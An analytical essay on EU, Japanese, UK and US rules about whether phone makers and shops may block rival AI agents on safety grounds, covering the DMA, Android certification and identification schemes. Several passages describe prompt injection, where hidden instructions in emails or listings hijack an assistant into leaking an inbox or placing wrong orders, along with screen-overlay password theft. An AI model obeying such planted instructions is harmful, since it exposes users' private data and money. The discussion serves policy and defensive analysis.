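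Google's figures compare sources of apps on the same system. In August 2025 it announced that developers would have to verify their identity even if they distributed Android apps outside the Play Store. It said it had found more than 50 times as much malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" as in apps on Google Play. Google has data on far more Android phones than anyone else, and there is little doubt that sideloaded sources carry more malware. But the category includes apps that criminals send by text message, and a reputable rival store may be much safer than those. Google also decides what counts as malware and published the figure in support of a rule it wanted.

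Independent researchers found a smaller gap using different data. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2021), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, studied installations on 12 million Android devices running security software from NortonLifeLock, where two of the three worked. The Play Store accounted for 87% of all installations and 67% of unwanted ones, while alternative app markets accounted for 5.7% of all installations and over 10% of unwanted ones. An installation from an alternative market was therefore a little over twice as likely to be unwanted as one from the Play Store.

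Neither figure is clearly wrong, because the gap between two and 50 depends largely on what each side counted. The researchers counted aggressive advertising software as "unwanted" along with malware, and they looked at app markets separately from browser downloads. They also found that most unwanted apps came through the official store, because most apps do. Review lowers the risk for each installation but still lets a lot of unwanted software through.

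The numbers companies publish most often are less useful than either of these. Google said it blocked 2.36 million apps from the Play Store in 2024 for breaking its policies. That shows how much work its reviewers do, but not how many dangerous apps they missed, and many of the blocked apps may have broken rules unrelated to malware.

A better comparison is now possible on iPhones in the EU, where people with identical phones can install apps from Apple's store or from others. Apple could publish the share of installations from each source that it later found to be harmful. An independent researcher would need to check how Apple chose the categories, and few people may use the other stores so far. But if outside stores had caused many infections, Apple would have had a strong reason to report them.

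Amazon or eBay could make the same mistake with agents by publishing how many automated requests they blocked. That number would include requests from scrapers, fraudsters and people's shopping assistants, so it would be a much poorer guide to safety than each agent's rate of refunds and fraud reports.

### From reviewing apps to judging agents

An app's code is largely fixed when a reviewer looks at it. If a tic-tac-toe game can't access the user's health data on the day of the review, it normally can't a month later. By contrast, an AI agent acts on whatever it reads, including product listings written after the review. It might order dishwasher tablets correctly a thousand times and then follow a prompt injection. Its maker may also replace the underlying model without changing anything on the user's phone.

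Apps can change after review too, so the difference is one of degree. Epic started its fight with Apple in August 2020 by hiding its own payment option in a version of Fortnite that Apple had approved, then switching it on from its servers. Apple removed the game. Apple's protection against a changed app was the power to cut it off, and a platform that admits agents needs this power even more.

The part of app review that checks whether permissions fit an app's purpose carries over well to agents. A reviewer can't predict everything a shopping agent will do, but can ask why it needs to read the user's messages. Refusing that access protects the messages however the model behaves, so this check is more useful for agents than for apps.

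A review before release is less useful for AI agents. A single security audit does not show that an outside agent will be safe next month, and a platform's approval before launch does not show this for its own agent. Both the agent maker and the platform would need repeated testing, which schemes for certifying AI assistants could provide.

The trial judge's 2021 finding that human review could not be automated may also be out of date. It predates AI models that can read an app's code, compare it with its description and flag unusual permissions. A court hearing the same argument about notarisation now would need new evidence. But AI reviewers would be vulnerable to some of the same tricks as the agents they review, so human reviewers may still be needed.

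Apple's defence also relied on customers having a choice between a closed phone and a more open one. That argument works fairly well for a shop, because someone who wants an agent to buy dishwasher tablets can easily use another shop. It works badly for WhatsApp, since a user who leaves has to persuade friends to leave too. It may be getting weaker for phones. Scott Morton points out that people generally carry one phone, and that almost all phones in Europe run Apple's or Google's system. In January 2026 the two companies announced a partnership on AI. If both systems favoured assistants built on the same company's models, switching phones would give users much less choice.

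The approach to warning screens in app-store cases applies to AI agents almost unchanged. A phone maker may reasonably warn users that an outside agent will be able to see their screen and act in their apps. It can show the same warning, at the same size and as often, before its own agent does the same. If the company thinks the warning would needlessly alarm its own customers, it should probably rewrite it for everyone.

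## What interoperability laws let a platform refuse

In the app-store cases, judges and authorities started from a rule that Apple or Google had made and asked whether the safety reason for it held up. Article 6(7) of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead starts by requiring the companies behind the largest operating systems to let other companies' products work with those systems, and it allows one ground for restricting this. A phone maker that cites safety must show that its reason fits that ground, even if the reason is otherwise good.

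Article 6(7) of the EU's Digital Markets Act applies only to operating systems and virtual assistants that the European Commission has listed when designating a gatekeeper. Amazon is a gatekeeper, but the article doesn't require it to let Meta's Muse use its shop, or require Meta to allow ChatGPT on WhatsApp. It does affect agents on phones. Google's Gemini can operate a supermarket's Android app in the background to reorder dishwasher tablets, and Article 6(7) will require Google to let rival assistants do the same.

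### The duty and its exception

A gatekeeper owes the duty in Article 6(7) to "providers of services and providers of hardware", with no minimum size. According to passages quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission held in a 2025 decision on Apple that the article doesn't limit which companies, apps or uses can benefit, and that Apple could not set such limits itself. Setting them would require examining each company's circumstances and how its exclusion affects competition, and lawmakers wrote the DMA to avoid such case-by-case inquiries. A start-up with a thousand users therefore has the same right as OpenAI, and so does a company with a bad privacy record, which is one of Apple's main complaints.

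The gatekeeper must open to rivals the same hardware and software features that its own products use. Wavesblog's *Biting into better interoperability* (2025), by a competition researcher who had worked on a civil-society submission in the Apple proceedings, explains how the Commission compares a rival's access with the gatekeeper's own. The rival must get the same feature. Its technical connection to that feature may differ from the gatekeeper's, but it must be equally effective in areas such as ease of use, data speed and battery consumption.

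This comparison also limits the duty. If a phone maker thinks that no assistant should see the screen while a banking app is open, it can hide the screen from every assistant, including its own, and rivals have no right to more access. Its safety reason is easier to believe because the ban also restricts its own assistant. Apple argues that the Commission's draft measures for Android exceed this limit by requiring access for uses that Google doesn't pursue with its own services.

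A gatekeeper could exploit the limit by withholding a new function from the EU, so that it has nothing to share there. But that would be expensive, and Scott Morton thinks Apple is unlikely to wait long before selling phones with its assistant Siri to 500 million Europeans.

Access must be free of charge. This is stricter than the Android Auto judgment, which let Google ask for a fair price, and it rules out the kind of fee that Meta set for assistants on WhatsApp. Wavesblog adds that access is hardly free if developers face delays and burdensome procedures. Apple calls the rule free-riding because Google would have to share AI models that cost billions to develop with companies that "bear little responsibility if things go wrong". Most of that complaint is about property, but the part about responsibility is about safety, since a company that doesn't pay for accidents has less reason to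 prevent them.

As an exception, a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" so that interoperability does not compromise the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features, as long as it duly justifies them. The gatekeeper therefore has to prove its case, as a dominant company does under Article 102, and an authority can reject a bad justification without examining internal communications. The wording also fits a safeguard on a connection better than a refusal to connect, so a flat refusal would presumably pass only if no safeguard could make the connection safe.

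### The 2025 decisions on Apple

On 19 March 2025 the Commission adopted two specification decisions on Apple, which spell out how a gatekeeper must meet a DMA duty. They don't find that Apple broke the law, and they impose no fine. Case DMA.100203 covers devices that connect to an iPhone, such as watches and headphones, and case DMA.100204 covers the process developers use to ask Apple for access to other functions.

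The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025) lists nine functions that Apple must open to any type of connected device, through documented interfaces and without extra steps for the user. Before the decision, for example, only an Apple Watch could show iPhone notifications with images and let the wearer reply to them, and only Apple devices received the Wi-Fi networks and passwords saved on the phone. When Apple improves one of these functions for its own products, it must offer the improvement to others.

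Some of this information is sensitive. A notification can contain a friend's message, and a saved Wi-Fi password can let a stranger onto a home network. The Commission did not accept this risk as a reason to keep the functions closed. For Wi-Fi passwords, it let Apple apply the same user controls and permissions it applies to its own devices, which in effect made the equal-treatment test binding.

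Apple argued that the measures endangered users' security and privacy. The Commission answered that Article 6(7) mentions neither. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission concluded from the legislative record that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as justifications, keeping only integrity.

Other articles of the DMA support this reading. Article 6(4), on apps from outside the official store, protects integrity but also allows strictly necessary settings that help users protect their security, provided these are not the default. A European Commission document on Apple's app-store terms quotes this provision. Article 7, which requires large messaging services to connect with smaller ones, names integrity, security and privacy together. This suggests that lawmakers would have named all three in Article 6(7) if they had wanted them there.

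The choice of word matters a great deal for AI agents. Security engineers usually divide their subject into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and an agent that reads someone's inbox mainly threatens confidentiality. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant forward the inbox to a criminal, the phone's operating system has still worked as designed. The same is true if the assistant orders the wrong tablets or copies a friend's messages to its maker's servers. An assistant that breaks out of its permissions or installs malware does threaten integrity, and one that slows the phone by listening all day arguably does too. But most of the risks a phone maker would want to cite against an outside agent fall outside the exception as the Commission read it in 2025.

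A narrow exception makes sense because a company can justify almost any refusal on privacy grounds, as the app-store cases showed, and other laws already protect users' data. But it also prevents a phone maker from citing some of the best-documented dangers. The Commission seems to have recognized this problem, since its July 2026 decision on Android lets Google require certification before an assistant gets the most sensitive functions.

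In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, the Commission also held that a gatekeeper may not justify a measure just by pointing out that other companies are outsiders and so "cannot be trusted". It considered trust a subjective judgment that lies entirely with the gatekeeper and that nobody else can verify. *Apple's EU interoperability order founded on narrow view of ecosystem 'integrity'* (Crofts, 2025) summarizes the Commission's position as being that Apple's trust in other companies isn't enough and that integrity has to be "objective".

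An independent laboratory can test a claim that a watch stores Wi-Fi passwords unencrypted, but not an objection that the platform doesn't know the company that makes it. A company's past data breach can also be checked, but since the Commission doesn't let Apple exclude particular companies, Apple could probably use the breach only to demand stronger safeguards.

Requiring verifiable reasons helps most where the platform holds all the data, because it keeps the platform from winning on its word alone. It helps less when the concern is what an assistant's maker does with messages on its own servers, because an independent expert who has only the app can't see that either. To rely on that concern, the platform would have to ask for evidence, such as an audit.

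The decision on requests, DMA.100204, deals with a subtler way of refusing. Apple made developers ask for each function they wanted. According to the passage that Wavesblog quotes, the Commission objected that this process causes delay and expense, and that developers have to guess which functions Apple's own products use and may have to reveal confidential plans to a competitor. It also objected that Apple keeps control over whether, when and how it grants access, although it may gain by refusing.

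The Commission nevertheless allowed the process for existing functions, because Apple had designed them before it had a duty to share them. Apple has to follow detailed conditions, and the Commission will review the results within two years. The Commission expects Apple to build access into new functions from the start.

The European Commission links to a tracker of requests that developers have made since 20 May 2025 and chosen to publish. If Apple refuses one company on a ground that it overlooks for another, readers may be able to compare the two requests there. So far, though, the process doesn't seem to work well for developers. FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026) reports that they still face uncertainty, delays and refusals. FSFE campaigns for free software and has intervened in court against Apple, so it hears mainly from people with complaints.

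Apple also asked the Commission to suspend some of the measures for connected devices. The Commission refused on 4 August 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission rejects Apple’s requests for annulment of interoperability decisions*. The news section of the online shop Galaxus reports that Apple had sought relief from five of the nine requirements, citing data protection, security and intellectual property. It also reports that the Commission called Apple's arguments "generic and hypothetical".

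### Apple's case against opening Android

In May 2026 Apple responded to the Commission's draft measures for AI assistants on Android, warning that applying the same measures to the iPhone would be unlawful. The measures bind only Google, but Apple has an interest in how the Commission reads Article 6(7).

Apple's argument begins with the powers an assistant needs. Under the draft, an assistant summoned by the user would receive a screenshot and could display its own content over whatever app was open. A malicious app summoned while the user was looking at their bank account could copy the bank's design, lay a false sign-in page over the real one and collect the password. Encryption can't protect data from software that already has access to it. A phone can also mishear a wake word, the phrase that summons an assistant, and the draft would let assistants control when recording stops. In 2017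 Burger King ran a television advertisement containing the words "OK Google" to set off viewers' Google speakers.

Apple says the draft leaves users with little protection beyond consent screens, and that consent isn't enough because people can't work out what several apps will learn about them when each holds a lasting permission and the permissions interact. It also argues that only the operating system can impose limits on the whole phone, however well an app developer behaves. The operating system can capture the screen inside a system process that no app can reach, leave sensitive content out of the capture, and give each app only the data its task requires.

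Apple proposes to send requests through a "trusted OS agent". If a user asked a rival assistant to order more dishwasher tablets, the assistant would pass the request to this agent, which would check that the user wanted the order, open the shop's app and place it. The rival assistant would never see the screen or the account. Apple says assistants could then compete on the quality of their AI rather than on how much privileged access they have.

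Apple is at least partly right about consent. Users can't knowingly accept a hidden instruction, and they can't consent on behalf of the friends who write to them. But the same is true of every assistant with these powers, including the phone maker's own. If a consent screen can't protect users from a rival assistant, the phone maker has to explain what else protects them from the one it built. Apple describes two recent cases to show how agents leak data, and both involved products from large platform companies. Researchers found that a single click could make Microsoft's Copilot leak a user's personal data, and that default permissions in Google's Vertex AI let a compromised model reach a customer's data.

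Apple's point about enforcement is also largely true, but it doesn't fully support Apple's position. An operating system can enforce a limit without its owner choosing which assistants get access or exempting its own. For example, the operating system would have to enforce a rule that no assistant may capture a banking app's screen, but the rule would apply to both Gemini and ChatGPT.

The trusted agent would protect private messages much better than consent screens do, because the rival's servers would never receive them. But Article 6(7) entitles rivals to the same features, and Apple offers them only equivalent ways to be summoned and an equivalent interface. An assistant that can't read the user's calendar or operate an app becomes a front end for the phone maker's agent. That agent would receive customers' requests to every competitor, and the competitors' assistants would repeat its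 mistakes. It could also follow the same hidden instructions as any other agent, because it would read the same product listings and emails. The proposal would be much more attractive if the phone maker's own assistant had to go through the same agent under the same limits, but Apple's summary doesn't include that requirement.

### The case for access

Scott Morton, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, worries about the effects of keeping rival assistants out. An assistant has to be easy to summon, see what the user is doing, act in other apps and use the phone's processing power, and the operating system controls all of these. On Android, for example, assistants read data from the user's apps through a shared database called AppSearch. Google gives access only to the default assistant, and a user can have only one default at a time, so someone who wants to try a rival alongside Gemini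 can't give it the same information.

Scott Morton's main evidence is the history of search. Google spent tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers, which kept rivals from getting the queries they needed to improve. European and American authorities then tried for more than a decade to repair the damage, largely without success. This could happen faster with AI assistants, because the company with the most users also learns the most from them. Authorities that wait for proof of harm are therefore likely to act too late. The comparison is imperfect because, as Scott Morton notes, competition among AI companies is arguably stronger today than it was in search when Google began signing those contracts.

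She also explains why a phone maker's idea of privacy may suit its business. Apple sells expensive phones with powerful chips, which can process personal data on the device. Makers of cheaper phones send more of the work to the cloud. Keeping data on the phone is better for privacy, but a safety standard that requires it would also favour Apple's products.

Apple and Scott Morton agree on more than their tone suggests. Apple's strongest points concern how much any assistant should be able to do, while Scott Morton's concern whether rivals can do as much as Gemini. A strict limit on every assistant, including Google's, would satisfy both on these points. They disagree mainly about timing. Apple says that AI changes too quickly, and its risks are too poorly understood, for a six-month specification procedure, and wants lawmakers to consider the matter in full. By the time lawmakers finish,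 the market may already have settled on one assistant.

### Data protection and cybersecurity law

If a gatekeeper can't cite privacy or security under Article 6(7), other laws have to protect both. The most important are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Most of the CRA's duties apply from December 2027.

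Critics say these laws are in tension with the DMA. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), published by a network of free-market think tanks, argues that broad interoperability conflicts with the CRA's principle of "secure by design", under which a product should allow only strictly necessary access. It adds that earlier interoperability cases involved well-defined technical protocols, whereas nobody can fully specify in advance how an AI system will behave. Apple similarly argues that each new interface adds to a system's attack surface, the points where an attacker might get in.

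The conflict between the DMA and the CRA is probably smaller than claimed. Article 8 of the DMA requires gatekeepers to comply with data protection and cybersecurity law when carrying out their DMA duties, so Google can't excuse a badly secured interface by saying the DMA required it to build one. The CRA requires manufacturers to limit attack surfaces, but it is hard to call an interface unnecessary when the DMA requires it and Gemini already uses the function behind it. The two laws would contradict each other only if no secure version of the interface existed, and then the integrity exception might well apply.

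Both laws also bind the maker of the assistant. When the woman in the earlier example writes to her brother about an illness, his consent to an assistant doesn't cover her. The assistant's maker therefore needs another legal ground for processing her message, and the GDPR is especially strict about health data. The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced already contained several legal grounds, so Apple's claim that the GDPR introduced them to end an over-reliance on consent is doubtful. If the assistant's maker has no lawful ground, a data protection authority can act against it, and the phone maker doesn't have to judge the matter alone.

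Authorities usually act after the harm, and a small developer outside Europe may be hard to reach, while a phone maker can cut off an app within minutes. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* makes a related objection to the July 2026 decision. It argues that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers vet them, and that the decision would give outside apps powerful permissions without that vetting. Samsung and other phone makers have less to gain than Google from favouring Gemini, though some offer their own assistants.

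Apple also complains that the Commission doesn't appear to have meaningfully involved the European Data Protection Board or the EU's cybersecurity agency. That criticism seems fair, because the Commission insists that someone other than the gatekeeper must be able to check a safety reason, and these two bodies are well placed to do it.

### The challenges in court

Apple has been trying to overturn Article 6(7) since November 2023, when it challenged its designation as a gatekeeper for the iPhone's operating system. It argued that the duty to open the system was disproportionate and violated its right to property under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

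On 8 July 2026 the General Court (2026) dismissed the challenge without deciding whether Apple was right about that. It held that Apple's argument against Article 6(7) was inadmissible, meaning that Apple couldn't raise it in that case, because the Commission had designated Apple under a different article. Article 6(7) only sets out what a company must do once it is a gatekeeper. Apple objected that it would then have to break the law before it could contest the article. The court answered that a gatekeeper can challenge it by suing over a specification decision, which puts Article 6(7) into effect without finding any violation.

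Apple is contesting both of the Commission's March 2025 interoperability decisions under the DMA in cases T-354/25 and T-359/25. It argues that the Commission exceeded its powers, breached the Charter and made errors in the technical measures for Wi-Fi, audio switching and pairing, according to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025). FSFE reported in July 2026 that the litigation was still open and that the court had allowed it to intervene. Apple must comply in the meantime unless the court orders otherwise.

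These cases could settle how much a gatekeeper may refuse. If the judges read "integrity" to include users' security, phone makers could cite prompt injection and data leaks directly, though they would still have to prove that each measure was necessary. If the judges found Article 6(7) itself unlawful, the Android decision would be at serious risk because it rests on the same article. If they agreed with the Commission, they would confirm that a gatekeeper can correctly identify a danger to users and still not be allowed to refuse access because of it.

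### Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States

Japan's smartphone law, which took full effect in December 2025, has a longer list of exceptions. Under the law, Apple and Google may not prevent other companies from using operating-system functions as effectively as their own products do. The two companies may still impose a restriction that is necessary for cybersecurity, users' privacy or the protection of children, if no less restrictive measure would readily achieve the same aim.

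A phone maker in Japan can therefore cite risks that the Commission's reading excludes, and the dispute is then over whether a milder measure would have been enough. The two laws would lead to the same result for many functions. If Apple refused to send notifications to another company's watch because they contain private messages, the Commission would reply that privacy is not a ground for refusal. Japan's competition authority could accept that ground and then ask why the permissions Apple uses for its own watch wouldn't be enough. The laws are more likely to lead to different results for AI assistants, because some of the dangers these assistants pose have no mild remedy that works reliably.

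Japan's approach makes it easier for phone makers to refuse on a pretext, since they can link nearly every refusal to one of the listed aims. The authority also doesn't have to argue that a real danger to users is legally irrelevant, which is hard to defend in public. The outcome then depends on how seriously the authority tests whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.

The United Kingdom has no general duty like Article 6(7). Under a 2024 law, its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first decides whether a company has "strategic market status" and then writes rules for that company. The CMA's *SMS Decision Notice* (2025) confirmed this status for Apple's mobile operating systems on 22 October 2025. Designation alone doesn't oblige Apple to open any function, because the CMA still has to impose a requirement. A company that breaks a requirement can avoid a finding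 against it if its conduct benefits users. The benefits must outweigh the harm to competition and be unachievable without the conduct, which must also be proportionate and not eliminate effective competition. Better security or privacy could count as a benefit, so the law doesn't rule out any safety reason in advance, but a company with a vague reason would struggle to show that the benefits outweigh the harm.

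In the United States, no federal law requires phone makers in general to open their systems to competitors, and since *Verizon v. Trinko* the courts have been reluctant to infer such a duty from antitrust law. Access to a function therefore depends on someone winning a lawsuit. In March 2024 the US Justice Department sued Apple, partly over its limits on other companies' smartwatches, including their use of iPhone notifications. A judge allowed the case to proceed in June 2025. The government has to prove that Apple holds a monopoly and harmed competition, and Apple can rely on security and privacy in its defence. The European Commission dealt with the same notifications in a six-month procedure, without having to prove monopoly or harm to competition.

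Congress considered a general rule in the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which a Senate committee approved in January 2022. The bill would have barred the largest platforms from unfairly favouring their own products. A platform could have defended its conduct as necessary for safety, privacy or security, but only by showing that the conduct was narrowly tailored and "nonpretextual". The bill never came to a vote in the full Senate.

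## Measures short of a ban

Most of the laws and rulings so far include a test of whether a less restrictive measure would have protected users about as well as a block. Instead of blocking outside AI agents, a shop can limit what they can access, cap their traffic, require the customer to approve each payment, cut off agents that misbehave, admit only agents that have passed a test, or ask agents to identify themselves.

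### Agents that identify themselves

A shop can't limit or suspend an agent that it can't recognise. The simplest identification is a name that the agent's software sends with each request, but a fraudster can send the same name. Google also publishes the network addresses of its hosted agents, which are harder to fake. Published addresses don't work for an agent that runs on the customer's own computer.

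Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that grew out of work at Cloudflare, uses cryptographic signatures instead. The agent's maker creates two matching keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one on its website. Whenever the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign a few details, including the shop's domain name and the signature's expiry time. The shop fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches. Only the holder of the private key could have produced a matching signature, and a thief who copies the signature can't use it at a different shop or after it expires. OpenAI signs ChatGPT's requests in much the same way.

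A valid signature proves who operates the agent, but not that the agent is safe or that a customer sent it. Even a fraudster can set up a website and publish a key. The signature becomes more useful over time, because the shop can link refunds and fraud reports to a particular agent.

Signatures suit agents that run on a company's servers. A browser on the customer's computer would need its own key, which the customer could copy and misuse, or would have to get a signature from its maker's servers each time.

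The card networks add vetting. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses similar signatures, but Visa first checks the agent's maker, and the shop can see from the signed message whether the agent has come to browse or to pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the customer's card number with a token that works only for one agent and within limits the customer has agreed to, so a stolen token is of little use.

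These schemes protect well against stolen cards and fake shopping agents. They don't help with an agent that fills carts and never pays, or one that sends unwanted messages, because no card is involved. They also let the card networks help decide which agents can shop, and the networks earn money when people pay by card.

Identification also makes an agent easier to block. A shop that recognises ChatGPT by its signature can refuse it with a single filter rule, while an agent that looks like an ordinary customer may get through, as most did against Cloudflare's filter in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. A shop that blocks every agent it recognises therefore gives agent makers a reason to leave their agents unlabelled, as Perplexity did with Comet. Makers would probably identify their agents more readily if the shop promised to refuse an identified agent only for a stated reason.

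### Narrow permissions and the customer's approval

A platform can let an agent do certain things and refuse everything else. For example, a shop might give an agent a token that lets it read past orders and fill the cart but not change the delivery address. The shop's servers check the token on every request, so the limit holds even if a prompt injection has taken over the agent.

Narrow permissions don't stop an agent from misusing what it is allowed to do. A hijacked agent allowed to reorder dishwasher tablets could order forty packs. Access to messages is harder to restrict, because an assistant that can't both read and send them isn't much use. The programmer Simon Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An attacker generally needs all three to steal data through a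 prompt injection. An assistant that summarises an inbox but can't send anything is therefore much safer than one that also replies, although its maker may still receive the messages.

How narrow a permission can be depends partly on what the platform has built, and platforms that complain about how much agents can see often haven't built a narrower option. For example, if an Android app's developer hasn't offered a task through App Functions, an agent has to operate the whole app and can reach whatever a person can.

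Asking the customer to approve each payment catches wrong purchases and many hijacked ones, as long as the customer sees the true details. A hijacked agent could show the customer a pack of tablets while ordering a phone, so the approval screen has to come from the shop or the bank. EU payment law normally requires banks to tie approval of an online payment to the exact amount and recipient, so the approval fails if either changes. But this would not catch an order for the wrong size of tablets at the right price.

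Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, covers the contents of the cart too. The customer signs either the finished cart or, if the agent will buy something later, limits such as a product and a maximum price. The signed record also helps settle later disputes about what the customer wanted.

People stop reading approval screens when they see too many. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, by two of Google's heads of Android security (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), quotes the security entrepreneur Ashwini Rao, who says this fatigue is much worse with agents because they work continuously through many steps. It makes sense to save approvals for steps that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a message to someone new.

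### Traffic limits and suspension

A rate limit caps how often an agent may load pages. It controls server load well and makes it harder for agents to tie up a seller's stock. The cap should normally apply to each customer rather than to each agent, because under a single cap on all of Muse's traffic, each customer would get less access as Muse gained customers.

Under EU rules, a company that shows people their accounts from several banks in one app may fetch a customer's data whenever the customer asks for it. Otherwise, it may do so only four times in 24 hours, unless the bank agrees to more. If the same rule applied to a million agents that each check second-hand watches every hour, their traffic would fall from 24 million page loads a day to four million, and people waiting for an answer would notice no difference.

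A rate limit doesn't prevent a single fraudulent order, and a platform can set it so low that it works as a block. An agent that needs to load thirty pages to reorder tablets can't finish if it is limited to ten. An API that handles the same order in two or three requests would remove most of that problem.

A platform can also admit an agent and suspend it if evidence of harm appears. This covers dangers that nobody thought to test for, but it doesn't help the first victims, and the platform would be judging evidence against a company that may be its competitor.

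### Android's 11 functions

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted its specification decision on AI assistants for Android (case DMA.100220), which combines several of these measures. The Commission says around 60% of European mobile users have an Android device. Google must open 11 functions to other companies' AI services on every manufacturer's Android devices. Access must be free and equally effective, as Article 6(7) requires, and Google can't require users to make a rival their default assistant first. As under the Apple decision, rivals must also get later improvements to these functions when Google's own services do.

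| Purpose | Open without certification | Google may require certification |
|---|---|---|
| Summoning the assistant | Long press on the home button; wake word, even with the screen off | |
| Understanding the user's situation | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on what the user is doing |
| Acting for the user | | Tasks that apps offer to assistants; operating apps in a separate window; changing phone settings |
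| Using the phone's resources | Google's AI models on the phone; the company's own models on the phone; running in the background | |

The user has to consent before an assistant gets access. For data stored on the phone and tasks inside apps, the app's developer must also have chosen to share them with assistants.

The certification scheme was a late addition. The April 2026 draft, described in the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, would have given all apps equal access, whether the user or the manufacturer had installed them. Wolters Kluwer observes that the five functions in the last column are almost exactly the ones most valuable to a competitor, because they let an assistant see what the user is doing and act on it. Without them, an assistant can answer a question but can't order the tablets.

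### How the certification will work

Google will write the certification conditions, which must be objective and apply equally to everyone. The conditions may cover privacy, security and integrity, but Google can't add commercial demands. This gives Google more discretion than the integrity exception in Article 6(7), as the Commission interpreted it for Apple in 2025.

The measures, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and to have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act on what the user wants. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for checking how well the assistant withstands attacks.

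A developer will be able to apply to Google or to an independent certifier. Either must answer within four weeks. Google has to publish draft conditions for comment by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May 2027, and must accept applications from that day. It has until 1 August 2027 to open the functions, and another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time.

Google may temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices could cause users immediate harm. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google also approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals.

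### Google as examiner of its rivals

Google will thus set the criteria that ChatGPT must meet to compete with Gemini. Wolters Kluwer objects that these criteria are too abstract for the Commission to check the way it could check whether a technical interface works. It also finds them hard to reconcile with the 2025 decision on Apple, in which the Commission did not accept a gatekeeper's distrust of companies as a reason to exclude them. Requiring a developer to have good procedures seems close to requiring that Google trust the developer.

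However, AI agents carry risks that watches and headphones don't. A watch that shows a message might leak it, but an AI assistant might also obey an instruction hidden in the message, and could then act in the user's other apps. Wolters Kluwer itself thinks this difference is the likelier explanation for the Commission's change of approach. The Commission took a similar view in a separate decision on the same day, about sharing Google's search data with rivals. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that Google may first assess whether sharing data with a particular company would create serious security or data protection risks.

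The difference in risk justifies a test, provided the test is specific. A certifier could measure resistance to prompt injection using rewritten attacks, as Chen and colleagues did. Google could publish the method and a pass mark that Gemini would also have to meet, so that Google couldn't set a standard its own assistant fails.

The requirement for advanced reasoning is harder to defend on safety grounds, because an assistant that can only reorder groceries is probably safer than one that can plan a holiday. The requirement may be meant to stop ordinary apps from calling themselves assistants to get access, but Google could also use it to exclude small, specialised competitors.

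An assistant can also change after the test, and the suspension power is meant to deal with such changes. Wolters Kluwer worries that the decision doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, and that Google's automated tools for disabling harmful apps have a record of false alarms. A small company could lose many of its users if its assistant were mistakenly suspended for even a week while Gemini kept working.

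Outsiders will also find it harder to notice such problems than they would have under the draft, which required Google to supply public versions of five kinds of progress report. Google now has to supply a public version of only one kind automatically, and of the others only if the Commission asks.

### Google's objections

Kleidermacher and Liderman welcome the idea of certification but argue that the final measures have dangerous gaps. Any app, certified or not, could get continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen. Users must also be able to bypass certification and let even an unapproved app operate other apps. Outside certifiers could admit assistants without Google's oversight. Kleidermacher and Liderman want Google and the phone manufacturers to have the final say on approving, suspending and revoking assistants.

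The complaint about access to the microphone and screen is a good one. Certification protects some of what an assistant learns from the screen to make suggestions, but an uncertified app could get the screen's live contents by another route. Kleidermacher and Liderman also describe the access as hidden. The Commission says that the same conditions for user consent and awareness will apply as for Google's own services, so a rival should be able to listen without the user's knowledge only if Gemini can.

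The bypass is dangerous because scammers already talk people through changing their phone settings. But Android has long let users give an ordinary app permission to read the screen and press buttons, through functions meant for people with disabilities. If the app comes from outside official stores, Google requires an extra step before the user can grant that permission. In November 2025 it promised a way for experienced users to install apps from developers it hasn't verified, designed so that a scammer can't easily rush someone through it. Similar obstacles could protect the bypass for assistants. If they are good enough for unverified apps, Google would have to explain why they aren't good enough for assistants.

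The dispute over certifiers is partly about terminology. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google chooses the certifiers and can revoke certificates, which is considerable oversight. But Google seems to lack the power to overrule a certifier before an assistant gets access. If it had that power, the certifiers would only be advisers, and Google, a competitor, would again decide whether ChatGPT could work properly on Android.

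Twelve security specialists signed the post by Kleidermacher and Liderman, which gives it some weight, but they signed in support of closer consultation with cybersecurity experts, which isn't the same as endorsing a veto for Google. Several work for testing companies, such as DEKRA and SGS, that could earn money from certifying assistants. One of the post's harshest criticisms, that the proposals are dangerous for everyone in the world, was about the April draft. The post's fraud figures show that criminals target phones, but they mostly cover scam calls, phishing and deepfakes, so they are of little use for estimating how much danger a certified assistant would add.

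In September 2026 Google challenged both July decisions in the EU's General Court (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). Google also argues that Android is already open to other services (Euronews, 2026, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*). Kleidermacher and Liderman point out that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. Those figures show that assistants can reach people as ordinary apps, but they don't address the complaint that only Gemini can use apps to order someone's groceries in the background.

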